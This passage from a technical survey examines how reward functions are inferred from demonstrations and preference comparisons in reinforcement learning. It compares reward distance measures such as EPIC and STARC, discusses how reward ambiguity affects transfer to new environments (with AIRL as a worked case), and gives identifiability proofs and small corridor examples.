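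A single choice between two actions is enough to show this. In the table, (1, 0) is the reward that gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second.

| Target | Deploy (1, 0) | Deploy (0, 1) | Deploy (0.5, 0) | Deploy (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) are different, but the loss between them is zero in both directions because they lead to the same action. The loss can also depend on which reward is the target and which is deployed. If the target is (1, 0), deploying (0, 0) can lose 1 because the planner may take either action. The loss is always zero when (0, 0) is the target.

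The loss violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the learner deploys (0, 1), which loses 1. Going through (0.5, 0) gives losses of 0 and 0.5, which sum to only 0.5. Going through (0.01, 0) instead gives a sum of 0.01, so the inequality fails even if its right-hand side is multiplied by a large constant.

With the planning loss, checking learned rewards against a proxy close to r* can fail badly, which matters if r* is hard to query directly. Comparing the proxy with r* and the learned reward with the proxy can both give tiny losses even when the learned reward is useless for r*.

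The choice of loss also affects how much can be gained by choosing well among the candidates. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, even the best choice has a worst-case loss of at least half the largest loss between two members of the feasible set. The planning loss has no such lower bound. In the original corridor, r_0 and r_press both fit the walk, and deploying r_0 when the target is r_press can lose all 3 units of return, since the planner may stay put throughout. But deploying r_press loses nothing for any target that fits, because the walk is the only optimal policy for r_press and is also optimal for every such target.

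### When the application is not yet known

Sometimes the learner has to produce a reward before anyone has decided how to use it. Someone may later ask for the return of some trajectory, for example, and there are too many trajectories to prepare an answer for each. For this case, Lazzati and Metelli use the largest error over all trajectories:

L_TR(r, r̂) = max_ω |G(ω; r) − G(ω; r̂)|.

If this loss is at most ε, r̂ gives the return of any trajectory to within ε. The same holds for the expected return of any policy, which is an average over trajectories. Preferences are predicted from the difference between two returns, so these predictions are off by at most 2ε.

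Planning with r̂ also loses at most 2ε. Let π be optimal for r and π̂ optimal for r̂ in the same environment. Replacing r by r̂ changes the return of π by at most ε, π̂ does at least as well as π under r̂, and changing back to r costs at most another ε:

J^π(r) ≤ J^π(r̂) + ε ≤ J^π̂(r̂) + ε ≤ J^π̂(r) + 2ε.

The maximum runs over all sequences of states and actions, including those that the current transitions make impossible, so these guarantees hold in any environment with the same states, actions and horizon. The loss is also easy to compute. Because any state-action pair can follow any other, the learner can add up the largest value of r − r̂ at each step, do the same for r̂ − r, and take the larger total.

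The wider guarantee makes the loss larger. For episodes that can occur in the original corridor, the returns under r_cell and r_press differ by at most 2. But if an episode could start in cell 3, three "stay" actions would earn 3 under r_cell and nothing under r_press. When the transitions are known and fixed, the learner can instead use the largest difference in expected return over all policies. This pseudometric is unaffected by reward differences at states that no policy can reach.

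For planning, L_TR is stricter than necessary. Halving r_press changes the return of the walk by 1.5 but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A distance meant for planning should be zero between two rewards that rank policies the same way.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a pseudometric on reward functions that does not change under potential shaping or positive scaling. Until then, researchers mostly tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and seeing how the policy behaved. A bad policy does not show whether the reward or the training caused the problem, and even when the policy is good, the reward may still fail in a slightly different environment.

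EPIC compares rewards in two steps. The first puts each reward into a standard form, which removes shaping:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ r(S, A, S')].

Here the reward may depend on the next state s', and S, A and S' are independent random draws from chosen distributions over states and actions. Shaping cancels because raising a potential Φ at s lowers r(s, a, s') and raises −E[r(s, A, S')] by the same amount. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

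In the original corridor, with γ = 1 and all combinations of cell, action and next cell equally likely, the EPIC distance between r_cell and r_press is 0.71. The standard form of r_cell depends only on the next cell and that of r_press only on the action, so they are uncorrelated. EPIC does not use the corridor's transitions, so the distance does not reflect the fact that the same walk is optimal for both rewards.

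Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for optimal policies. If π_B is optimal for r_B, then

J*(r_A) − J^π_B(r_A) ≤ 16 K ‖r_A‖ · D_EPIC(r_A, r_B) / (1 − γ),

where ‖r_A‖ measures the size of r_A. K is large when the optimal policies for the two rewards often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. Under uniform coverage it can reach the number of possible transitions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions, so the bound says little unless the distance is tiny. Its strength is that it holds for any transition probabilities for which K covers the optimal policies.

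They also argue that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Suppose every action leads to a random state and rewards depend only on states. Then all policies have the same return, so using the wrong reward causes no regret, however much it differs from the true reward.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid this obstacle by fixing the transitions. Their Standardised Reward Comparison metrics also have two steps. A linear function c removes potential shaping as well as any change to the rewards of individual next states that leaves their average under p the same. The result is then divided by its norm, which removes scale, and a metric m gives the distance:

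d(r1, r2) = m( c(r1)/‖c(r1)‖, c(r2)/‖c(r2)‖ ).

If c(r) is zero, it stays at zero. One suitable c replaces r(s, a, s') with the average over S' of r(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S'), where V^π is the value function of any fixed policy π. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

For the two-action rewards in the table above, c subtracts the mean when π is uniformly random. With Euclidean norms, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) both become (0.71, −0.71), so the distance between them is 0. Both are at distance 2 from (0, 1) and 1 from (0, 0). These distances are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality.

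Skalse and colleagues prove regret bounds in both directions. There is a constant U such that, whenever J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(r1, r2).

Here J1 and J2 are expected returns under r1 and r2. If an optimiser moves from π1 to a policy that r2 ranks at least as high, the loss under r1 is therefore at most a multiple of the distance, relative to the full range of returns. There is also a constant L > 0 such that, for every pair of rewards, some π1 and π2 with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) satisfy

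J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(r1, r2).

A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any two pseudometrics with both properties agree up to constant factors, so STARC is unique up to those factors. EPIC has neither property, because its regret bound is relative to the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the range of returns is small, and because some pairs of rewards rank policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance.

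STARC's lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which need not be optimal for either reward. The diner's true reward is at distance 0.009 from the reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake. It is at distance 1.73 from a reward of 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0.99 for the soup, although a planner using that reward serves muffins and loses nothing while they last. This strictness is useful only if the menu may change.

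### How well the distances predict behaviour

Gleave and colleagues ran experiments in which a simulated point mass has to steer around a wall to a goal. The reward learned from numerical labels had an EPIC distance of 0.04 from the true reward, and the reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07. Policies trained on these two rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to much worse policies. The same pattern held when they moved the wall.

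They also designed a reward to get a misleadingly low distance from the true reward. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited place, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Measured on data from random behaviour, its distance was only 0.02, yet policies trained on it failed. Using a mix of random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's standard form uses impossible transitions, where a learned reward can be very inaccurate because its training data included none. The paper's own distance, DARD, reduces this problem by using the environment's transitions. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric.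 In a continuous robot-arm task, however, sampling noise gave an estimated STARC distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

More recent work has focused on these practical difficulties. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that an agent moving only between neighbouring cells in a 10 × 10 grid can make fewer than 400 transitions, out of at least 10,000 combinations of start and end cell. They object that STARC needs value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as the policies that a direct comparison is meant to avoid computing. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's standard form so that it tolerates missing transitions. In their tests, SRRD recognised rewards inferred from the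 same agent better than earlier distances did.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Language models wrote reward code for simulated robots and revised it after seeing the trained policies. EPIC distance to the benchmark's own reward did not predict a policy's score, with correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks. On the ten robot-arm tasks, five rounds of revision brought the reward significantly closer to the benchmark's in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and moved it further away in 10.

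This is consistent with the regret bounds, which are about optimal policies. With limited training, a reward that is easier to learn from can produce a better policy than one closer to the target. The robot-arm score also counted successful episodes instead of the benchmark reward, and the coverage came from competent policies, which Gleave and colleagues warn is too narrow. Most of the rewards were already fairly close to the target, at distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.65 for random rewards. EPIC may therefore be good at detecting a badly wrong reward but poor at ranking reasonable ones.

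All of these comparisons require a known reward to measure against. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends such distances for offline evaluation on datasets that contain the true rewards. A learner that has only feedback can compute the distance between any two members of R_F, but not the distance from either one to r*.

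## Using any reward that fits the feedback

Few learners compute a feasible set. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the most popular methods for learning from demonstrations or comparisons find some reward r̃ in R_F and deploy the object z that minimises L_g(r̃, z), as if r̃ were the target. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* describes such methods as "best-case", because for planning they solve

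min_π min_(r∈R_F) [J*(r; p') − J^π(r; p')].

This expression is zero for any feasible reward paired with a policy that is optimal for it. Because the objective is the same for all of these pairs, some other part of the algorithm has to choose among the feasible rewards.

### How algorithms break ties

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes a linear program that finds rewards, each within a fixed range, under which the demonstrator is optimal. The program maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and the value of the next best action, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards. The zero reward makes every gap zero, so it is the solution only if the penalty is very heavy.

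Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, also use a margin, but require a larger one over alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Among the rewards that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest weights. Cao and colleagues point out that Ratliff and colleagues explicitly do not try to estimate the true reward.

The two kinds of margin can favour different explanations of the same walk. Among rewards x · r_cell + y · r_press in the original corridor, with no single reward above 1, the walk can beat the best alternative by at most 1. Both r_cell and r_press reach this maximum, so they tie under a plain margin. If we instead require a margin equal to the number of actions that differ from the walk, the constraints become x + y ≥ 1, x + 2y ≥ 2 and x + 3y ≥ 3. The smallest weights that satisfy them are x = 0.3 and y = 0.9, which explain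 the walk mostly by a liking for pressing.

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) replaced the margin with a likelihood in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They look for the most random distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average for each feature in a list. With deterministic transitions, this makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return, and the learner chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this principle picks out one policy to explain the demonstrations, but many rewards can explain that policy. If the demonstrations contain only perfect walks, the likelihood has no maximum, because multiplying r_cell or r_press by an ever larger constant brings the probability of the walk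 closer to 1. The learned reward then depends on when the optimiser stops or how heavily it penalises large rewards.

Learning from comparisons usually works the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) fits a neural network to people's choices between short clips by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, and trains a policy on the network's output. Suppose people prefer the walk to three "stay" actions 73% of the time, so that every reward on the line x + 3y = 1 fits equally well. Gradient ascent here always moves in the direction (1, 3), so it stops at (0.1, 0.3) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (1, 0), which is r_cell, if it starts from (0.9, −0.3). In the corridor with six cells and five steps, an agent with the first reward walks to the far end, while an agent with the second stops in cell 3, even though both rewards were fitted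 to the same data and only the optimiser's starting point differed.

### When any feasible reward will do

This practice has several advantages. The learner only has to find one reward and solve one planning problem, without describing the whole feasible set. The reward can be a large neural network, because fitting it requires only gradients. In one important case, choosing arbitrarily among the rewards that fit also does no harm.

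Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known β, and the learner will act in the same environment. All feasible rewards then differ from r* only by shaping, so switching between them changes every policy's return by the same amount. The planning loss and the imitation loss of any policy are therefore the same under any feasible reward r̃ as under r*. Soft-optimal planning with r̃ also returns exactly π^E, so the learner can use it to reproduce the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that all feasible rewards rank policies in the same order in the training environment for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators too.

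An optimal demonstrator gives no such assurance, even in the training environment, because the feasible set always contains r_0, for which every policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate show that this problem disappears for planning if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability and the learner knows this. All feasible rewards then have the same optimal policies, although they can still rank suboptimal policies differently. In a deterministic environment, a positive margin over every alternative trajectory also solves the problem, because the demonstration is then the only optimal behaviour.

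Experiments in unchanged environments are consistent with this. Fu and colleagues gave their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), 50 demonstrations of each of several simulated control tasks. AIRL scored 1839.8 on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, where the demonstrator scored 1811.2, and 1238.6 on a four-legged "ant", where the demonstrator scored 1537.9. GAIL, a method that imitates without recovering a usable reward, did about as well, scoring 1642.8 on Half-Cheetah and 1358.7 on the ant. Fu and colleagues concede that such experiments amount to testing on the training set.

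### Why the choice matters in a new environment

The guarantee for soft-optimal demonstrators holds only under the transitions p of the training environment. Fu and colleagues illustrate how it can fail under other transitions, using an example with three states, S, A and B. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either state. The true reward is +1 for each step taken from A, −1 for each step taken from B, and 0 in S, so the best policy always chooses a. A second reward pays +1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and nothing elsewhere. Without discounting, the second reward equals the true reward plus a shaping term, with potentials of 0, 1 and −1 for S, A and B.

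If the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B, then b becomes the better action under the true reward. The second reward still favors a, and an agent that follows it loses 1 in true reward on every round trip when it could have gained 1. Shaping under the new transitions would have moved the bonus to b, but the learned reward still includes the shaping from the old transitions.

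Skalse and Abate prove that if the transitions change in any state, even slightly, feasible rewards can be as far apart as their STARC metric allows in the new environment, whichever of the three standard models describes the demonstrator. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on the transitions. The proof for changed transitions uses rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5. Adding M to the reward for one outcome and subtracting M from the reward for the other leaves the average unchanged. If the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.49, the average shifts by 0.02M, which is 20 when M is 1,000. Limiting the size of rewards limits this shift, since with M at most 1 it is at most 0.02. But such a limit does not help in the three-state example, where every reward is already between −1 and 1.

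Lazzati and Metelli add the practical objection that the usual methods do not estimate the loss L_g(r*, z) of what they deploy, so a user cannot tell a harmless choice from a disastrous one. This loss can be as large as the diameter of the feasible set, which is the largest loss between any two of its members.

### The AIRL transfer experiments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall their earlier proof that exact transfer to arbitrary new transitions requires knowing the reward up to an added constant. Fu and colleagues tried to achieve this by learning a reward that depends only on the state.

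AIRL trains a policy π and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator and not from π:

D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / [exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s)].

The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). When π matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere, so f equals log π^E(a | s). If f can be any function of state and action, this is a reward for copying the demonstrator's actions, and it is of little use once those actions stop working. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

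f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function h absorbs the shaping, and only g transfers to the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions g equals the true reward plus a constant.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first tested whether learned rewards still work after the transitions change, using random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while a reward that could also depend on actions did little better than random behaviour. Two larger tests followed. In the first, a point mass learned to reach a goal by passing a wall on the left, then had to pass on the right in a new maze. In the second, a simulated ant learned to run forwards, then had to move with two of its front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives the paper's mean scores over five runs, and higher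 is better. GAN-GCL is a related adversarial method that judges whole trajectories.

| What transfers | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

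In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true one. In the ant task, it led the ant to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, reaching about 41% of the score that the true reward produced. The other methods failed to move the ant forwards at all. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state didn't help GAN-GCL, which had struggled to learn a reward even for the original tasks. Two tasks with five runs each are a small sample, but the differences are large.

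The restriction also reduces performance when nothing changes. In the ordinary imitation tests, AIRL's score fell from 1839.8 to 891.9 on Half-Cheetah and from 1238.6 to 1089.3 on the ant.

### What the state-only restriction requires

The true reward must depend only on the state, which is false for an agent that likes pressing. In cell 3 of the original corridor, "right" and "stay" have the same result, so no state-only reward can make a soft-optimal agent favour "right" there, as r_press does. Cao and colleagues give the general test. A state-only reward fits a soft-optimal policy exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

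(1/β) [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ Σ_s' [p(s' | s, a) − p(s' | s, b)] v(s')

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. There are usually far more equations than unknowns, so many policies fail the test.

Fu and colleagues also require the environment to be "decomposable", which means that all states must be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The three-state example fails this condition because S is not linked to A or B. In the original environment, rewards of −3 in S, 4 in A and 2 in B give the same total for each round trip as the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. If a new environment lets the agent remain in B, doing so looks like the best option under the false reward, which gives 2 per step, but the agent actually loses 1 per step.

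Later work found that linking all the states is not enough. Cao and colleagues observe that an environment with a single action can satisfy the condition, although watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward. A less artificial case is a robot whose state includes the weather. If the weather changes at random, all states can be linked, but we cannot tell from the robot's behaviour whether it prefers rain or sun, because its actions don't affect the weather. That preference matters once the robot can travel to a drier town. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has a negative result for environments with variables that the agent cannot influence.

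Cao and colleagues prove the exact condition for soft-optimal demonstrators whose policy fits some state-only reward. The state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. Any non-constant function of the weather alone violates this condition, because actions don't affect the weather. Linking all the states is sufficient when transitions are deterministic and the agent has a real choice of next state, or when there are as many independent actions as possible next states.

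*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different replacement for Fu and colleagues' condition. It requires P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that large random transition matrices satisfy this condition with high probability. They attribute AIRL's poor transfer in several studies to the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm. They recommend one algorithm for learning the reward and another, which reuses past data, for training in the new environment.

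Better training may well help, but the rank condition does not rule out ambiguity as a cause. The robot in the changing weather also satisfies the condition if it can eventually get from any state to any other, yet how its reward depends on the weather remains unknown. The random matrices also leave out the structure that causes the ambiguity, since they let every state lead to every other and include no variables that the agent can't control.

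Other researchers still use a single reward but change how the learner selects it. *BC-IRL* adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations, and reports more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in difficult generalisation tests.

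## Requiring all remaining rewards to agree

Deploying an arbitrary feasible reward does no harm if every feasible reward leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a test of whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose. A data source is a function f that maps each reward r to the data f(r) that an unlimited sample would reveal, such as the policy of a soft-optimal agent. An application is a function g that maps each reward r to the output g(r) that would be right if r were the target, such as the set of optimal policies in some environment.

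Each function sorts all possible rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group if the function has the same output for both. Skalse and colleagues call this the function's invariance partition. A learner that observes f(r*) can narrow the target down to one group of f, and this group is the feasible set R_F. If the whole group lies inside one group of g, every feasible reward gives the right output. The data source is therefore sufficient for the application, whatever the target is, when

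f(r1) = f(r2) implies g(r1) = g(r2), for all rewards r1 and r2.

The partition of f then refines the partition of g, meaning that each group of f lies within one group of g. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f "no more ambiguous" than g.

Four rewards in the corridor illustrate this. The first two are r_cell and r_press. The third, r_shaped, is the shaped copy of r_cell, with an added bonus of 1 for the first press and a penalty of 1 for the next action. The fourth, r_half, gives 0.5 for each press.

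| Function of the reward | Groups |
|---|---|
| Data: soft-optimal policy with β = 1 | {r_cell, r_shaped}, {r_press}, {r_half} |
| Data: report of the reward for the first press | {r_cell}, {r_shaped, r_press}, {r_half} |
| Application: best walk in the original corridor | {r_cell, r_shaped, r_press, r_half} |
| Application: best walk in the longer corridor | {r_cell, r_shaped}, {r_press, r_half} |

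In the longer corridor, the learner needs to know whether to stop in cell 3. The soft-optimal policy is sufficient for this, and it also separates r_press from r_half, which this application does not require. The report about the first press produces three groups, while the application has only two. It is still not sufficient, because it puts r_shaped and r_press in the same group even though they lead to different walks. In the original corridor, either data source is sufficient because the same walk is best under all four rewards.

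Refinement covers every possible target, so it gives a learner a guarantee before it sees any data. A source that fails the test may still be enough for a particular target. For example, if the target is r_cell, the report gives a reward of 0 for the first press, and only r_cell fits. The two data sources in the table are incomparable, meaning neither refines the other. Together they separate all four rewards, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone.

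### Changes to the reward that leave the data the same

We can also describe the partition of f by listing the changes to a reward r that leave f(r) the same. Such changes include potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistribution over next states. Redistribution changes r(s, a, s') for individual next states s' but keeps the average Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) r(s, a, s') the same. Transitions with probability zero do not affect the average, so their rewards can change freely.

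The table's row on rankings comes from Skalse and Abate, and the other rows come from Skalse and colleagues. The results assume discounting, one starting state, unlimited data and, for the noisy models, a known β. "Changes" in the redistribution column refers to redistribution among next states that can occur.

| Computed from the reward | Potential shaping | Redistribution over next states | Positive scaling | Changes on impossible transitions |
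|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | same | changes | changes | same |
| Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | same | same | changes | same |
| Ranking of all policies | same | same | same | same |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | same | same | same | same |
| Noiseless ordering of fragments | changes | changes | same | same |
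| Noiseless ordering of full trajectories | same | not settled | same | same |

For the first four rows, the list is complete, apart from changes at states that the agent can never reach. An optimal policy also stays the same under many other changes. We can pick any function Ψ of the state as the new optimal value function and then use any reward r' that satisfies

Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) [r'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

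with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Such a change can make a bad action much better or worse, as long as the action remains suboptimal.

The first row depends on letting people compare a transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Skalse and colleagues use this comparison to recover the transition's reward, which is (1/β) log(q/(1 − q)) if a person prefers the transition with probability q. It is unclear what this comparison would mean to a real person. If people only compare fragments of the same length and there is no discounting, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change their answers. But the constant matters when an agent can end an episode early, because a large positive one makes it worthwhile to keep going.

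Noiseless orderings are harder to characterise because their ambiguity depends on the environment. Suppose pressing one button once is worth exactly as much as pressing another twice, with the second press discounted. This tie determines the ratio between the two buttons' rewards. In other environments, a noiseless ordering of fragments reveals only the order of individual rewards and which of them are zero.

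Noiseless comparisons between outcomes can reveal too little to identify the best action. Suppose an agent makes one choice and then the episode ends. A safe action earns 2, while a gamble earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, so the safe action is better on average. If winning the gamble earned 5 instead of 3, the gamble would be better, with an average of 2.5. A person who never errs ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the cases. Repeated comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise can distinguish them, because with β = 1 the person prefers winning to the safe outcome 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. A noiseless comparison of the gamble itself with the safe action would also distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences between probability distributions over trajectories reveal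 the reward up to shaping, positive scaling and changes at transitions that the agent cannot reach.

### Proof for a Boltzmann-rational agent

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. The proof that these transformations preserve the policy is short. Redistribution does not change Q*(s, a), which depends only on average rewards. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a, and an equal shift for all actions does not change the softmax.

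For the other direction, suppose r1 and r2 have the same policy π. Let V*(s) be the largest of the values Q*(s, a) in state s. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s), known as the advantage of action a, is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest. The policy reveals it, because the most probable action is a best action:

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = (1/β) [log π(a | s) − max_b log π(b | s)].

Both rewards therefore have the same advantages, or Q1 − V1 = Q2 − V2. Now shape r1 with the potential Φ(s) = V1(s) − V2(s). Its new optimal action values are

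Q1(s, a) − Φ(s) = Q1(s, a) − V1(s) + V2(s) = Q2(s, a),

so the shaped reward has the same optimal action values as r2. These values determine the average immediate reward, because

Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) r(s, a, s') = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) V*(s').

The shaped reward and r2 thus have the same average for every state and action, which means that they differ only by redistribution.

The proof for soft-optimal agents is similar but uses soft values. Although the two models assign different probabilities to the same actions, they leave exactly the same ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same definitions to agents that do not discount by a constant factor at each step. This is relevant to human data because, as Skalse and Abate note, many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically.

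### Ordering data sources by ambiguity

If the agent can reach every state, five rows of the table form a chain:

noisy comparisons of fragments ≤ noisy comparisons of full trajectories ≤ Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy ≤ ranking of all policies ≤ set of optimal policies.

Each item contains enough information to compute everything to its right. Any of the noisy sources is therefore enough to find an optimal policy for the training environment. But noiseless comparisons of fragments do not belong in this chain, since they can fail to determine even the best action.

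Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking of policies may be better than preserving only the optimal ones, because practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy. The noisy sources preserve the ranking, but an optimal demonstrator generally does not. A planner that learns from an optimal demonstrator and fails to find the diner's muffin may therefore choose soup instead of cake. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal policies are guaranteed to reveal the full ranking only when the environment has one state and two actions.

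The order also limits what any analysis of the data can achieve. An object that we can compute from another is at least as ambiguous as the original. For example, an agent might act at random 10% of the time and otherwise pick equally among all optimal actions. We can compute its policy from the sets of optimal actions and vice versa, so we learn nothing more about the reward from its mistakes. Noise is informative only if it depends on how much reward the agent would lose by a mistake, as in the softmax models.

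Q-functions and full-episode returns are incomparable because redistribution preserves the Q-function but can change episode returns, while shaping changes the Q-function but preserves episode returns if the potential is zero at the start.

### What changes in a new environment

Redistribution preserves averages only under the transition probabilities that define it. Suppose the learner trains under p and deploys under p', and let u(s, a) be any function. Skalse and colleagues prove that some redistribution of r* under p has average reward exactly u(s, a) under p', for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The rewards of the possible outcomes must satisfy two linear equations. Their average under p must equal the average of r* under p, and their average under p' must equal u(s, a). These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions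 are never multiples of each other.

Data that redistribution does not change therefore do not constrain the average rewards of these actions in the new environment, so feasible rewards can be as far apart as a STARC metric allows once the transitions differ anywhere. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every policy the learner might observe.

These proofs require rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution cannot change them, and the remaining ambiguity comes from shaping. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, but only if the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the state the agent reaches. A reward without access to the next state can include only the average bonus, which depends on the old transition probabilities. This is why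 the bonus for choosing action a becomes misleading in the three-state example of Fu and colleagues.

A change in the discount factor causes trouble for a similar reason. Shaping under the old factor γ can be split into shaping under a new factor γ' and a remainder:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s').

The remainder is a reward for arriving in s', and the data don't limit its size. If Φ(s') = 100 and the discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the learned reward includes a spurious penalty of 5 for every visit to s'.

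Transfer is still possible between some environments if the space of rewards is narrower. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one environment identify a soft-optimal agent's reward only up to a subspace specific to that environment. The learned reward transfers only if the part of the reward that the demonstrations identify overlaps enough with the part that matters under the new environment's transitions.

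### When a single reward disagrees

Exact agreement requires no prior over rewards and no bound on their size. For standard data sources, the theorems let a designer check for agreement before collecting data. If it holds, any algorithm that finds a feasible reward will produce the right output. These are considerable advantages when the behavioural model is right and the environment stays the same.

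Lazzati and Metelli object that the test ignores how much harm a disagreement would cause. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, and the feasible set contains two rewards.

| Reward | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 1 − Δ | 1 | 0 |

Action a1 is best under r1 and a2 is best under r2, so exact agreement fails for any Δ > 0. But if Δ is 0.01, choosing a1 loses at most 0.01. Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing a1 and a2 equally, but this is a mistake because it loses 0.5 if r1 is the target. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss chooses a1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and loses at most Δ/(1 + Δ), which is about 0.0099 when Δ is 0.01.

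Skalse and Abate acknowledge that sorting rewards into groups cannot distinguish small errors from large ones, which is one reason they also use distances. However, a small planning loss does not imply a small distance. With Δ = 0.01, the STARC distance between r1 and r2 is about 0.50 on their scale from 0 to 1, because a2 compares differently with the other actions under the two rewards. This would matter to someone who needs the whole ranking, but not to someone who can simply choose a1.

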